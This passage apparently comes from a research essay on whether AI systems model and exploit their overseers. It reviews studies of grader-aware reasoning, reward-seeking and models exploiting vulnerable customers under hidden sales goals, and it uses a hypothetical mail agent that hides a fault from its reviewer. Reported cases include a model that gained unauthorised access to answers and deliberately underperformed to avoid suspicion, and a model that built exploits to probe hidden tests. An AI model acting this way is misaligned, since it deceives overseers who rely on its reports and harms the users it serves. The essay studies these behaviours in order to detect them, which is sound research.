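Neither study shows a model working out what its evaluator wants and planning its behavior accordingly. Evidence that models do this is more recent and mostly concerns *graders*, the automated processes that score a model's work during training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of training that rewarded ability on difficult tasks, before any safety training. As this training continued, the model wrote more about how a task might reward, score or monitor it. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. In one scenario, where falsifying a log would let it avoid a penalty, it wrote that the scoring might use a language model to "evaluate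 believability".

The researchers stress that this reasoning is not harmful in itself. In one scenario it increased while the rate of misbehaviour ended up about where it had started. They also found it to be rare in everyday use, confirming it in roughly 0.01% of sampled conversations with an internal coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. But a low rate could also mean that a model has stopped writing such thoughts down. In the log scenario, this reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between late training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model behaved well for good reasons or had learned not to mention its reasons.

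A model may mention a grader without being influenced by it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this influence by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a late o3 version, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

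The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. Each mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even though it believed the leadership wanted the opposite. In an earlier version of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

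This is much better evidence that a model represents its evaluator than the two earlier studies provide, because the documents described only what the grader rewards and gave no examples of a model acting on it. The main limitation is that the version of o3 used had not been through safety training. The experiment also changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, whereas exploiting a person's weakness requires knowing what she will fail to notice.

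An incident that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos comes closer. The model had gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation. Højmark and colleagues also describe a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden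 tests, though it was probing software rather than a person.

None of this shows that current models plan around a particular human overseer's blind spots. But a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked has less reason to behave well where it expects no check. If the mail agent worked this way and had learned that the reviewer never opens the storage code, its behaviour would be least reliable there.

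## Where adaptive explanation ends and manipulation begins

The mail agent knows that its plan sometimes brings deleted messages back. It tells the reviewer only that all tests passed, which is true, and she approves. This looks like manipulation, but it is hard to say why. A rule against it should still allow honest explanations that leave things out, such as the agent's earlier sentence that the desktop may show deleted messages for up to a minute. That sentence omitted nearly all of the 1,200 changed lines, and it helped her.

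### True statements and complete ones

Requiring an AI to say only true things would not stop the agent, because the tests did pass. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the similar example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

*Truthful AI* calls a system narrowly truthful if it avoids falsehoods. To be broadly truthful, it must also, among other things, avoid misleading people with true statements. The paper recommends enforcing only narrow truthfulness, because broad truthfulness is too vague to turn into a standard. Under the narrow standard, an AI can nearly always stay silent.

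The paper proposes countering misleading truths with follow-up questions, a method it calls truthfulness amplification. The reviewer could ask whether she would change her mind if she spent a day researching the plan herself. An agent that keeps to the truth would have to say yes or refuse to answer, and a refusal would be a warning. She can ask this even if it has never occurred to her that deleted messages might come back, so the method helps where general suspicion does not.

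But the agent can answer only if it can predict what would change her mind, which requires a user model. A false answer would also be hard to prove false. *Truthful AI* suggests asking the AI instead whether an independent auditing firm would judge its statements misleading, since the firm could check that answer later. Either way, the reviewer has to remember to ask, and she may forget if she is in a hurry.

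Requiring the agent to tell her everything relevant would rule out its silence about the fault, but also every explanation she has time to read. A more workable rule would require the agent to disclose only facts that would change her verdict. The fault is one of these, since hearing about it in plain words lowers her confidence in the plan to 13% even when she also sees the test results. The agent could leave out the details of the locks, which probably wouldn't change her verdict.

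This rule is harder to apply when a sound plan has a harmless oddity that looks like a fault, because mentioning the oddity might make her reject the plan. The agent should still tell her and briefly explain why it thinks the oddity is harmless, even though she will sometimes reject good work as a result. If the agent may hide whatever it considers harmless, she has no protection when it is wrong.

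Courts have held doctors to an even stricter standard. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite Chester v Afshar (2004), in which the court found a surgeon at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known.

### Could the AI admit its reasons?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions.

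Their definition suggests testing whether an explanation would still work if the AI said why it chose it. For the manipulative explanation, the agent would have to tell the reviewer that it mentioned only the tests because they were enough to win her approval, and left out a fault because she would otherwise have said no. She would then reject the plan. For the honest explanation, it would say that it mentioned the one-minute delay because she knows what customers do, and skipped the locks because they don't affect customers. That would give her no reason to change her verdict. The agent can pass this test without telling her everything.

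Some manipulation happens in the open, though. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation but points out that it fails for guilt trips. The agent could tell the reviewer that her colleagues have worked on this for months and will miss their launch if she says no. She can see what it is doing and may approve anyway.

Carroll and colleagues would keep covertness in the definition of manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it and does not accept it. But elsewhere in the paper they describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. A guilt trip that the reviewer notices and resents does not fit either category well, because she has not accepted the influence but can still reject the plan.

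For oversight, the more serious problem is influence that works even when it is fully disclosed. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, a reviewer who lets the AI design its own check can know exactly how the check works and still approve 40 of 50 flawed plans. Susser and colleagues could reply that this is not manipulation, because the AI hides nothing about its method. That may be right, but the flawed plans still get into the program, so ruling out manipulation is not enough for oversight.

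### Influence that respects her reasoning

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how a message persuades. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. It may bypass the person's reasoning, so that they never evaluate the influence. It may also counter that reasoning, for example by stirring up a fear that overrides their considered judgement.

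"All tests passed" is hard to classify on this account. Test results are relevant evidence, and in the earlier calculation the reviewer updated her belief correctly by Bayes' rule, but the agent had chosen which evidence she saw. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way of altering the setting in which someone chooses. They consider such changes manipulative when, for instance, they use a bias to hide the most relevant information or distract from it. Whether that applies here depends on whether the reviewer's failure to wonder what the AI left out is a bias. If she trusts the AI because it has reported faults before, her inference is reasonable but rests on a false premise.

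Their account is clearer about the raw log line she cannot read. They say arguments in technical language the listener can't understand are not rational persuasion, and may be manipulation disguised as it. So the agent could not defend itself by pointing out that it had shown her the log.

People use mental shortcuts all the time, so a ban on relying on them would rule out most good writing. The agent may put the one-minute delay in the first paragraph because it knows that she stops reading early. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition allows this, since it counts exploitation as manipulation only if it is also likely to damage her decision-making, and here it improves it. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic images of smoking's harms, which can persuade people without telling them anything new and do not seem clearly manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard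 to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite health research and shame a client about her body in the same conversation.

They rank personalisation as the least risky of the six mechanisms of persuasion they examine, and suggest that speakers may even have a responsibility to fit rational arguments to the listener. They think personalisation is dangerous mainly because knowing a person makes other techniques work better. For example, someone prone to anxiety may be easier to manipulate through fear.

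One of their examples of harmless personalisation is recommending a train to a traveller in a hurry for its speed, and to one who worries about the climate for its low emissions. Each traveller hears the argument most likely to persuade her. This is acceptable as long as the speaker hasn't left out anything that would change her mind, such as a much higher fare.

### Incentive, intent and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss the problems with each and do not settle on one definition.

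A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram of the training setup and checking whether any path runs from the system's output, through the person's beliefs, to the reward. If the mail agent is trained on approvals, such a path exists because its summary changes what the reviewer believes, and her belief determines whether she approves.

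But an honest summary of a sound plan earns its reward in the same way. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises and would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe. A system may also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training. Looking for incentives therefore helps a designer spot risky training setups, but it cannot show whether a particular message was manipulative.

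Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. An agent that represents its reviewer and plans around her weakness has intent. An agent whose training fitted its behaviour to that weakness may not, even if it sends her the same message. If manipulation required intent, the second agent might not count as manipulating her, even though she would approve the same flawed plan.

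Leaving intent out creates the opposite problem, because an agent that happened to omit the fault once while trying random outputs would count as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues mention a position between the two from the philosopher Baron, who argues that a human manipulator only has to pursue an aim and be reckless about how he achieves it. This would fit an agent that pursues approval without regard for what the reviewer ends up believing.

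*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI's intent from its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or foreseeable effects. The last approach resembles negligence. Under it, a company that rewards its agent for winning approvals could be responsible for the result even if the agent planned nothing. The paper adds that intent becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers.

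Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of *harm* under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If the agent had said nothing, the reviewer would have stayed at 50% and rejected the flawed plan, so the message harmed her under this definition. But if she approves anything above 45%, she would have approved the plan without any message, so "all tests passed" did not harm her, although the agent still hid the fault. If we compare the message with an honest explanation instead of silence, she is worse off in both cases.

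Carroll and colleagues worry that choosing the comparison will be politically contentious, since people disagree about which changes in someone's opinions are bad. This is less of a problem in oversight, because whether a plan restores deleted messages is a question of fact.

### Judging explanations by her verdicts

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation does not by definition reduce a person's autonomy, and that researchers have to test whether it does. Researchers can test an overseer's judgement more easily than her autonomy. If judgement is the test, an explanation is acceptable when it improves her ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, but not when it only makes her approve more of them.

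This test can't be applied to a single message, because discrimination depends on verdicts about many plans. Suppose half the plans in a batch are flawed, but the tests pass on all of them. Without explanations, the reviewer is 50% sure of each plan and rejects them all. If the agent always tells her that all tests passed, she approves them all. Her approval rate rises from 0% to 100%, but her discrimination stays at zero. If the agent knew about every fault and described each one plainly, she would approve the sound plans and reject the flawed ones, and her discrimination would be 100 points.

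Researchers can run this test without knowing the agent's motives, and it detects absorbed weaknesses as well as deliberate exploitation. But an agent that knows which plans are flawed could also raise her discrimination without explaining anything, by scaring her away from those plans with an invented story about a reviewer who lost his job. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process. The invented story would be a harmful process even though it led to a good outcome.

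Researchers could partly solve this by including plans with faults the agent has missed. A reviewer who has only learned to follow the agent will approve these plans, while one who understands them may catch some of the faults.

The average can also hide a rare deception, much as average scores hid the harm to 2% of users. If the agent misleads her about one of 50 flawed plans and she judges every other plan correctly, her discrimination is still 98 points.

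An explanation can also make the reviewer's judgement worse without being manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone can have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Similarly, an agent that has not found a fault in a plan can sincerely convince the reviewer that the plan is sound. That is just as dangerous for the mail program, but it is an honest mistake rather than manipulation.

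### Does simplifying already mislead?

Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanation as model reconciliation, which depends on leaving things out, and they write that lies and explanations are "inexorably connected". One reason is that an explanation constructed after a decision may describe reasoning the system never used. Another is that the shortest explanation may work only because the system leaves the listener's false beliefs uncorrected, which one could call lying by omission. They then restrict the word "lie" to statements the system knows to be false, but they do this to simplify the discussion, so it does not answer the sceptic.

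The server notifies each device of a deletion, and the copy expires after a minute if the notice gets lost. Suppose the mail reviewer believes instead that the server deletes all stored copies once a minute. Her belief is wrong, but she correctly expects a delay of up to a minute. The agent can spare her several paragraphs of explanation by leaving the belief alone. An exploiter would also leave a false belief alone if it helped a bad plan through, but in that case correcting the belief would change her verdict, and here it would not. The agent has to judge this for her because she doesn't know her belief is wrong.

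So simplifying does decide part of the question for her, because the agent has assumed that she cares about what customers notice. If the company also has a legal duty to erase some messages immediately, she may never learn that the plan affects that duty.

Human experts make such choices too. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote Oliver Wendell Holmes, a nineteenth-century doctor who thought patients had no more right to the whole truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. They report that support for this attitude has fallen considerably among doctors and patients. They also ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor holds back part of the truth, and the same question applies to a reviewer's approval.

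The sceptic is right that any usable explanation partly decides for the listener what matters, but some of these choices are easier to overturn than others. An agent can give the reviewer a summary together with the material it left out, answer her questions, and suggest that a colleague who knows servers look at the storage code. An agent that has simplified honestly loses nothing by doing this, while one that depends on her not looking would risk exposure. But this difference may offer little protection to a reviewer who never has time to look.

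### What people say they would accept

Chakraborti and Kambhampati's survey of 147 people gives some evidence of what behaviour the public accepts. Participants read about two teammates searching a building after an earthquake and rated on a five-point scale whether certain behaviour was acceptable. Forty-nine people imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot.

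In the first scenario, one teammate steers the other towards a different part of the building by falsely reporting that an area is clear. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this *belief shaping*. Participants split for and against it in all three conditions. Telling them that the misled teammate would probably find out made little difference.

Participants were more tolerant of white lies, such as the false claim about a blocked door. About 60% approved when the listener was a robot. Support disappeared once they heard that the teammate would probably find out, except when the listener was a robot. Many people in this scenario seem to have applied a rough version of the openness test to humans but not to machines.

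The true after-the-fact summary, that two parts of the building did not connect, had the widest support. More than half of those with a human teammate approved. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation and 20 points higher when a robot received it. Most people do not seem to share Sreedharan and colleagues' concern about explanations constructed afterwards, as long as the explanation is true.

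These results only weakly support letting an AI tell white lies to its overseer. No survey respondent took the role of the person being lied to. The questions also stated that the lie helped the team or achieved its purpose, which a real overseer could not know. Unlike a teammate in a rescue, an overseer also has the job of checking the AI's work.

### What an outsider could check

Suppose an outside investigator can see the agent's messages, the plans and the reviewer's verdicts, and can run experiments, but can't see why the agent chose its words.

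| Criterion | What the investigator could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether each statement is true | Whether the agent believed it |
| Completeness | Whether adding an omitted fact changes her verdict | Whether the agent knew that fact |
| Openness | Whether a stated reason for the framing changes her verdict | Whether that was the real reason |
| Respect for reasoning | Whether the message uses known tricks or language she can't follow | Whether the agent chose it for that effect |
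| Incentive | Whether training rewarded approval, if the developer shares its records | Whether the agent acts on the incentive |
| Intent | Whether omissions change when the reviewer's habits change | Whether the agent planned them |
| Harm | Whether she would have decided better with silence or an honest explanation | Which comparison is the right one |
| Effect | Her discrimination on plans with known faults | How she does where nobody knows the answer |

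*Truthful AI* prefers truth to honesty as a standard partly because outsiders can check whether a statement is true. Checking honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and rewarding honesty could encourage a system to believe convenient falsehoods. Intent is at least as hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues note that some ways of measuring it require access to a system's goals and its model of the world, which are usually implicit in language models. They hope that methods for reading a model's internals will help. The reviewer could ask the agent for its reasons, but an agent that left out a fault might also leave out its reasons for doing so.

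The investigator can therefore establish that "all tests passed" misled the reviewer without knowing whether the agent meant it to. That is enough to reject the explanation, but not to decide what to do about the agent. If the agent never tested what happens after a deletion, it needs better tests. If it found the fault and didn't mention it in order to win her approval, better tests won't help, and the developer has reason to recheck every plan she approved based on the agent's explanations.

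## Testing whether an AI uses a person's weakness against them

An investigator who can't see why the mail agent chose its words can still test it by changing who reads them. Suppose the agent describes the fault to a reviewer who knows servers, but leaves it out for one who doesn't and says only that all tests passed. The agent then seems to withhold the fault when the reader would miss it. The investigator can also keep the same reviewer, mix sound plans with flawed ones, and count how many flawed ones she accepts after reading the agent's explanations. Researchers have used both methods, but mostly on simulated customers and paid volunteers rather than people who oversee an AI's work.

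### Changing one sentence about the listener

Companies that put an AI assistant on their website write its instructions, which customers never see and which may include a sales goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such an assistant uses a customer's weakness to reach that goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

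The study covers 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in areas such as health, housing and insurance. The researchers asked each model for advice 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the company's goal, so a model that pushed the goal argued against its own earlier advice.

They wrote every customer message twice, changing one sentence. In one message the customer disclosed a weakness, such as being too anxious to think straight, and in the other she said the opposite. Each of the 15 models answered both messages without a goal and with four kinds of instruction:

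- The overt instruction simply stated the goal.
- The covert instruction added that the assistant must hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser.
- The policy instruction said that management and the legal team had approved the goal.
- The incentive instruction offered 100 points for success and told the assistant to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears.

This produced 619,600 replies. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the disclosure. A reply counted as exploiting if at least one sentence used the disclosure as a reason, or as pressure, to take that option, decide now or stop asking others. Sympathy alone did not count. This definition of exploitation is narrower than the one used so far, because the reply has to use the weakness openly.

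A goal may make an assistant pushier with everyone, so the researchers measured how much more it raised exploitation for the customer with the weakness:

τ = (E_goal, weakness − E_no goal, weakness) − (E_goal, opposite − E_no goal, opposite)

Here E is the share of replies that exploit what the customer disclosed. Suppose the goal raises this share from 2% to 30% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 20% for customers who say money is no issue. Then τ is 28 − 18, or 10 percentage points. Statisticians call this a *difference-in-differences*.

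In the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with the overt instruction and 69.3% with the incentive. The values of τ for these models, in percentage points, depended heavily on the weakness:

| What the customer discloses | Overt | Covert | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Financial strain | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
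| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| No one to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

In most of the exploiting sentences addressed to distressed customers, the assistants offered relief. One assistant, whose goal was to keep a customer with a head injury out of the emergency room, replied that since the customer felt so overwhelmed, the best thing to do was rest and sleep it off. In most of the exploiting sentences addressed to customers who were short of money, the assistants presented the cost as a saving or an investment.

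The incentive instruction in effect told the models to build a user model, and they then targeted distress and financial strain more. But the instruction also offered points, so the experiment can't show whether the user modeling or the points caused the increase.

Having information about a weakness did not always lead a model to exploit it. Under the overt instruction, GPT-5.4 mini pushed the goal in 31.3% of replies, but it exploited financial strain less often than its opposite. It once advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the $120 seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, while the three Gemini models followed the overt instruction in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies.

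### Ignorance as a weakness

The weakness that matters most in an overseer is a gap in her knowledge. An assistant has to say something about a person's anxiety to exploit it openly, but it can exploit her ignorance of a risk just by leaving the risk out. If the mail agent told the reviewer only that all tests passed, Jiang and colleagues would count this as a push but not as exploitation, because no sentence uses her unfamiliarity with servers as a reason to approve. The negative figures for customers with little knowledge therefore offer limited reassurance about overseers.

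An assistant can also use the comparison customer's claim to know how such things work, for example by telling her that someone with her experience can safely skip an inspection. A negative τ may therefore mean that the models flattered knowledgeable customers more, not that they protected the others.

The models sometimes exploited ignorance, usually with flattery or appeals to authority and to what other people do. For example, GPT-4.1 mini told a buyer unfamiliar with cars that many customers in the same situation skip the independent inspection and feel great about their purchase.

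The study also measured only what the assistants wrote. The same push may work better on someone who can't judge it. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) that did measure people's choices. When GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective, the odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, although participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

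Researchers could adapt the method to oversight by having one reviewer write that she has never worked on the storage code and another write that she maintains it, then counting how often the agent reports a storage fault to each. A clear difference would not prove that the agent was trying to exploit the first reviewer's inexperience, because it could also leave out a fault if it underestimated what a novice can understand. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) describes condescending replies to people from marginalised groups and warns that models may distribute reliable information unequally.

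### Whose goal it was

The company gave the assistants their goal, so the study shows how models pursue someone else's aim, not whether they would form such an aim themselves. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models learned from users' ratings to target the users who were easiest to exploit. Telling the mail agent to get its change approved by Friday is much like the overt instruction, while training it on approvals is more like those experiments. A model that refuses to exploit people when instructed to might still learn to do it in training.

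Every goal also went against the model's own recommendation, which makes the replies easier to interpret. But an agent usually argues for a plan it chose itself. Researchers then have no conflicting recommendation to compare its explanation with, so they need some other way to know that the plan is flawed.

### Recognising exploitation from the conversation

An outside auditor may see a conversation without seeing the assistant's instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to distinguish, without those instructions, sales pushes that exploit a person's weakness from ordinary sales talk. Given only the reply, the best of these detectors was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%.

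The detectors did better, at 83%, when they also read the customer's message. In a further test, the researchers kept the reply but replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, which often changed whether the reply counted as exploitation. When it did, a detector that saw only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96% of the time. The judges found most of the swapped conversations unnatural, but the second detector was still right on 94% of the natural ones. So an auditor who reads only the agent's explanations and knows nothing about the reviewer would miss some exploitation that is plain from the whole exchange.

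Detectors did worse on weaknesses that were missing from their training data. The researchers trained detectors on three of the four weaknesses and tested them on the fourth. These detectors had a 73% chance of rating a random exploiting reply above a random non-exploiting one, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four. Overseers have weaknesses unlike any of these four, such as trusting a long list of passing tests.

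It was even harder to tell whether a push came from a hidden goal. Under the covert instruction, detectors trained only on overt replies ranked the closed-source models' pushes barely better than chance (53%). Training on a mix of instructions that included covert ones raised this to 84%. An auditor might therefore recognise that a reply exploits someone but not know whether the company asked for it.

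### Differences that an honest adviser would also show

A difference between replies to the matched messages is not enough to show exploitation, because a good explainer also adapts to the listener. It should give an anxious customer shorter sentences and tell a customer who is short of money which option costs less. Jiang and colleagues therefore counted only uses of the disclosure that favoured the goal. This depends on judging individual sentences, and even their two human annotators agreed less about exploitation than about pushing.

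The method also misses tricks that work on everyone. If an assistant overwhelms every customer with claims, it may be severely exploiting them in the usual sense while τ stays at zero. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is one of the most effective tactics an AI can use. To find such tricks, researchers have to look at what people accept when the AI is wrong.

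### Explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether difficult factual claims were true. Some saw an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which judged 78% of the claims correctly. Others saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or only the claim.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Right when it was wrong |
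|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and the passages (73%), and took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation instead of 2.5. But the explanation matched the passages in accuracy only because ChatGPT was usually right. When ChatGPT was wrong, anyone who also gave the wrong verdict had agreed with it. Readers of the explanation therefore accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 22 points. Readers of the passages, who never saw ChatGPT's verdict, reached the same verdict in 79% and 46% of these cases, a gap of 33 points.

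When readers caught a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called one claim false and then listed facts that supported it. Wrong explanations from better models may not contradict themselves, and training on human approval can remove such contradictions, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately had GPT-3 argue for wrong verdicts, whereas ChatGPT's wrong explanations were mistakes. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing the AI's response. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the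 wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations of headlines also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and honest explanations may have changed beliefs less because people were often right already.

People who said they knew more about a headline believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to check it. An agent that looked only for overseers who admit ignorance would therefore miss some who are easy to mislead. Danry and colleagues also report in the 2025 version of the study that people found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, which protected them more than claimed knowledge did.

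### Do explanations always make this worse?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to create the situation of an overseer who can follow an explanation but can't solve the problem. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each right verdict. Their acceptance rates give the discrimination in the last column:

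| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The researchers conclude that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because full reasoning did equally well and every kind of explanation did better than none. The figures better support their claim that people accepted wrong answers least often when they also saw arguments against them. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the difference between 6 and 21 points could be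 due to chance.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of responses) and the full reasoning least often (56.5%). A developer who chose between the two by asking users would pick the one-sided argument, which led users to accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

Other experiments disagree about the effect of explanations:

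- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.
- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction could tell right from wrong fairly well. Explanations raised their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.
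- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers from which people recovered from 27.5% to 47.5%.

The LSAT result may differ because those questions test reasoning about a text the reader has in front of her, so she can check an explanation against it. The mail reviewer could likewise check an explanation against the code if the agent pointed her to the line that causes the fault. By contrast, someone who doesn't know enough physics to follow a solution can only judge how convincing it sounds.

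Researchers can also see an improvement in discrimination where there is none if they test the effects on right and wrong advice separately. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, explanations significantly raised the share of right advice people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant. When the researchers compared the two effects directly, they found no significant difference.

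### When the explanation responds to the reader

Si and colleagues gave everyone the same explanations and suggested customised ones as a possible remedy for overreliance. Later results from Palod and colleagues give some reason to try this. In their study, people who thought they could solve a problem given more time were right 64.0% of the time with arguments for and against, but only 51.8% with a summary of the reasoning. People who said they knew the answer did better with the summary (79.2%) than with the arguments (61.5%). These groups were small, and participants sorted themselves into them. If the pattern holds, an AI that knew how familiar a reader was with a problem could choose the format that helped that reader most or least.

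*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes timing explanations according to a person's trust in the AI. It hypothesises that if she gets supporting explanations only when her trust is low, she will ignore good advice less often, without as large an increase in how often she accepts bad advice. An exploiter could use the same drops in trust to learn when a flawed plan needs a better defence.

A conversation lets an AI respond to everything the reader says. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had GPT-4.5 discuss science, logic and probability questions with students and argue for assigned answers. In the first experiment, each student had five conversations, and in the fifth the model always argued against the student's initial answer. It persuaded 82% of them when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, but the difference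 was not significant. The students' accuracy on this question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

The students learned whether to trust a model only when the researchers showed them the right answer after each conversation. Across the experiments, those who got this feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. The mail reviewer's situation is closer to that of the students without feedback, since she may not learn for months that a plan she approved was flawed.

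Live conversations were far more persuasive than a fixed hint that gave only the answer. This could be because the model adapted to the student, or because it could also give reasons, which the hint did not. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. After the first experiment, students who had talked to the always-wrong model noticed it was often wrong, but thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

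### Tests that need an answer key

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tests whether nine language models agree with a user's wrong answer more often when they are given a description of the user. Each model gets a multiple-choice question and is told that the user strongly believes a particular wrong answer. The test measures whether the AI gives in to the user, but it doesn't measure whether the user judges the AI's work better. To measure that, researchers would need to vary what the AI knows about real reviewers and then test how well those reviewers tell sound plans from flawed ones.

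Any such measurement requires someone to know which plans are flawed. That is possible for exam questions and for code that experts have already checked, but not for work that no one can check, which is where an overseer depends most on the AI's explanation. Researchers can plant faults in otherwise sound plans, but planted faults may be easier to find than the agent's own. An agent might also suspect that it is being tested, as did the version of o3 that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, and report a planted fault for that reason.

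## Building systems without models of humans

Planted faults are a weaker test if the agent knows enough about its examiners to recognise which faults were planted. The most radical response is to build systems that know as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant asked AI safety researchers to work more on this approach, because nearly all the practical proposals of the time involved a system learning about human preferences or judgement. They did not think their arguments settled the matter.

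### Auditing a transit plan

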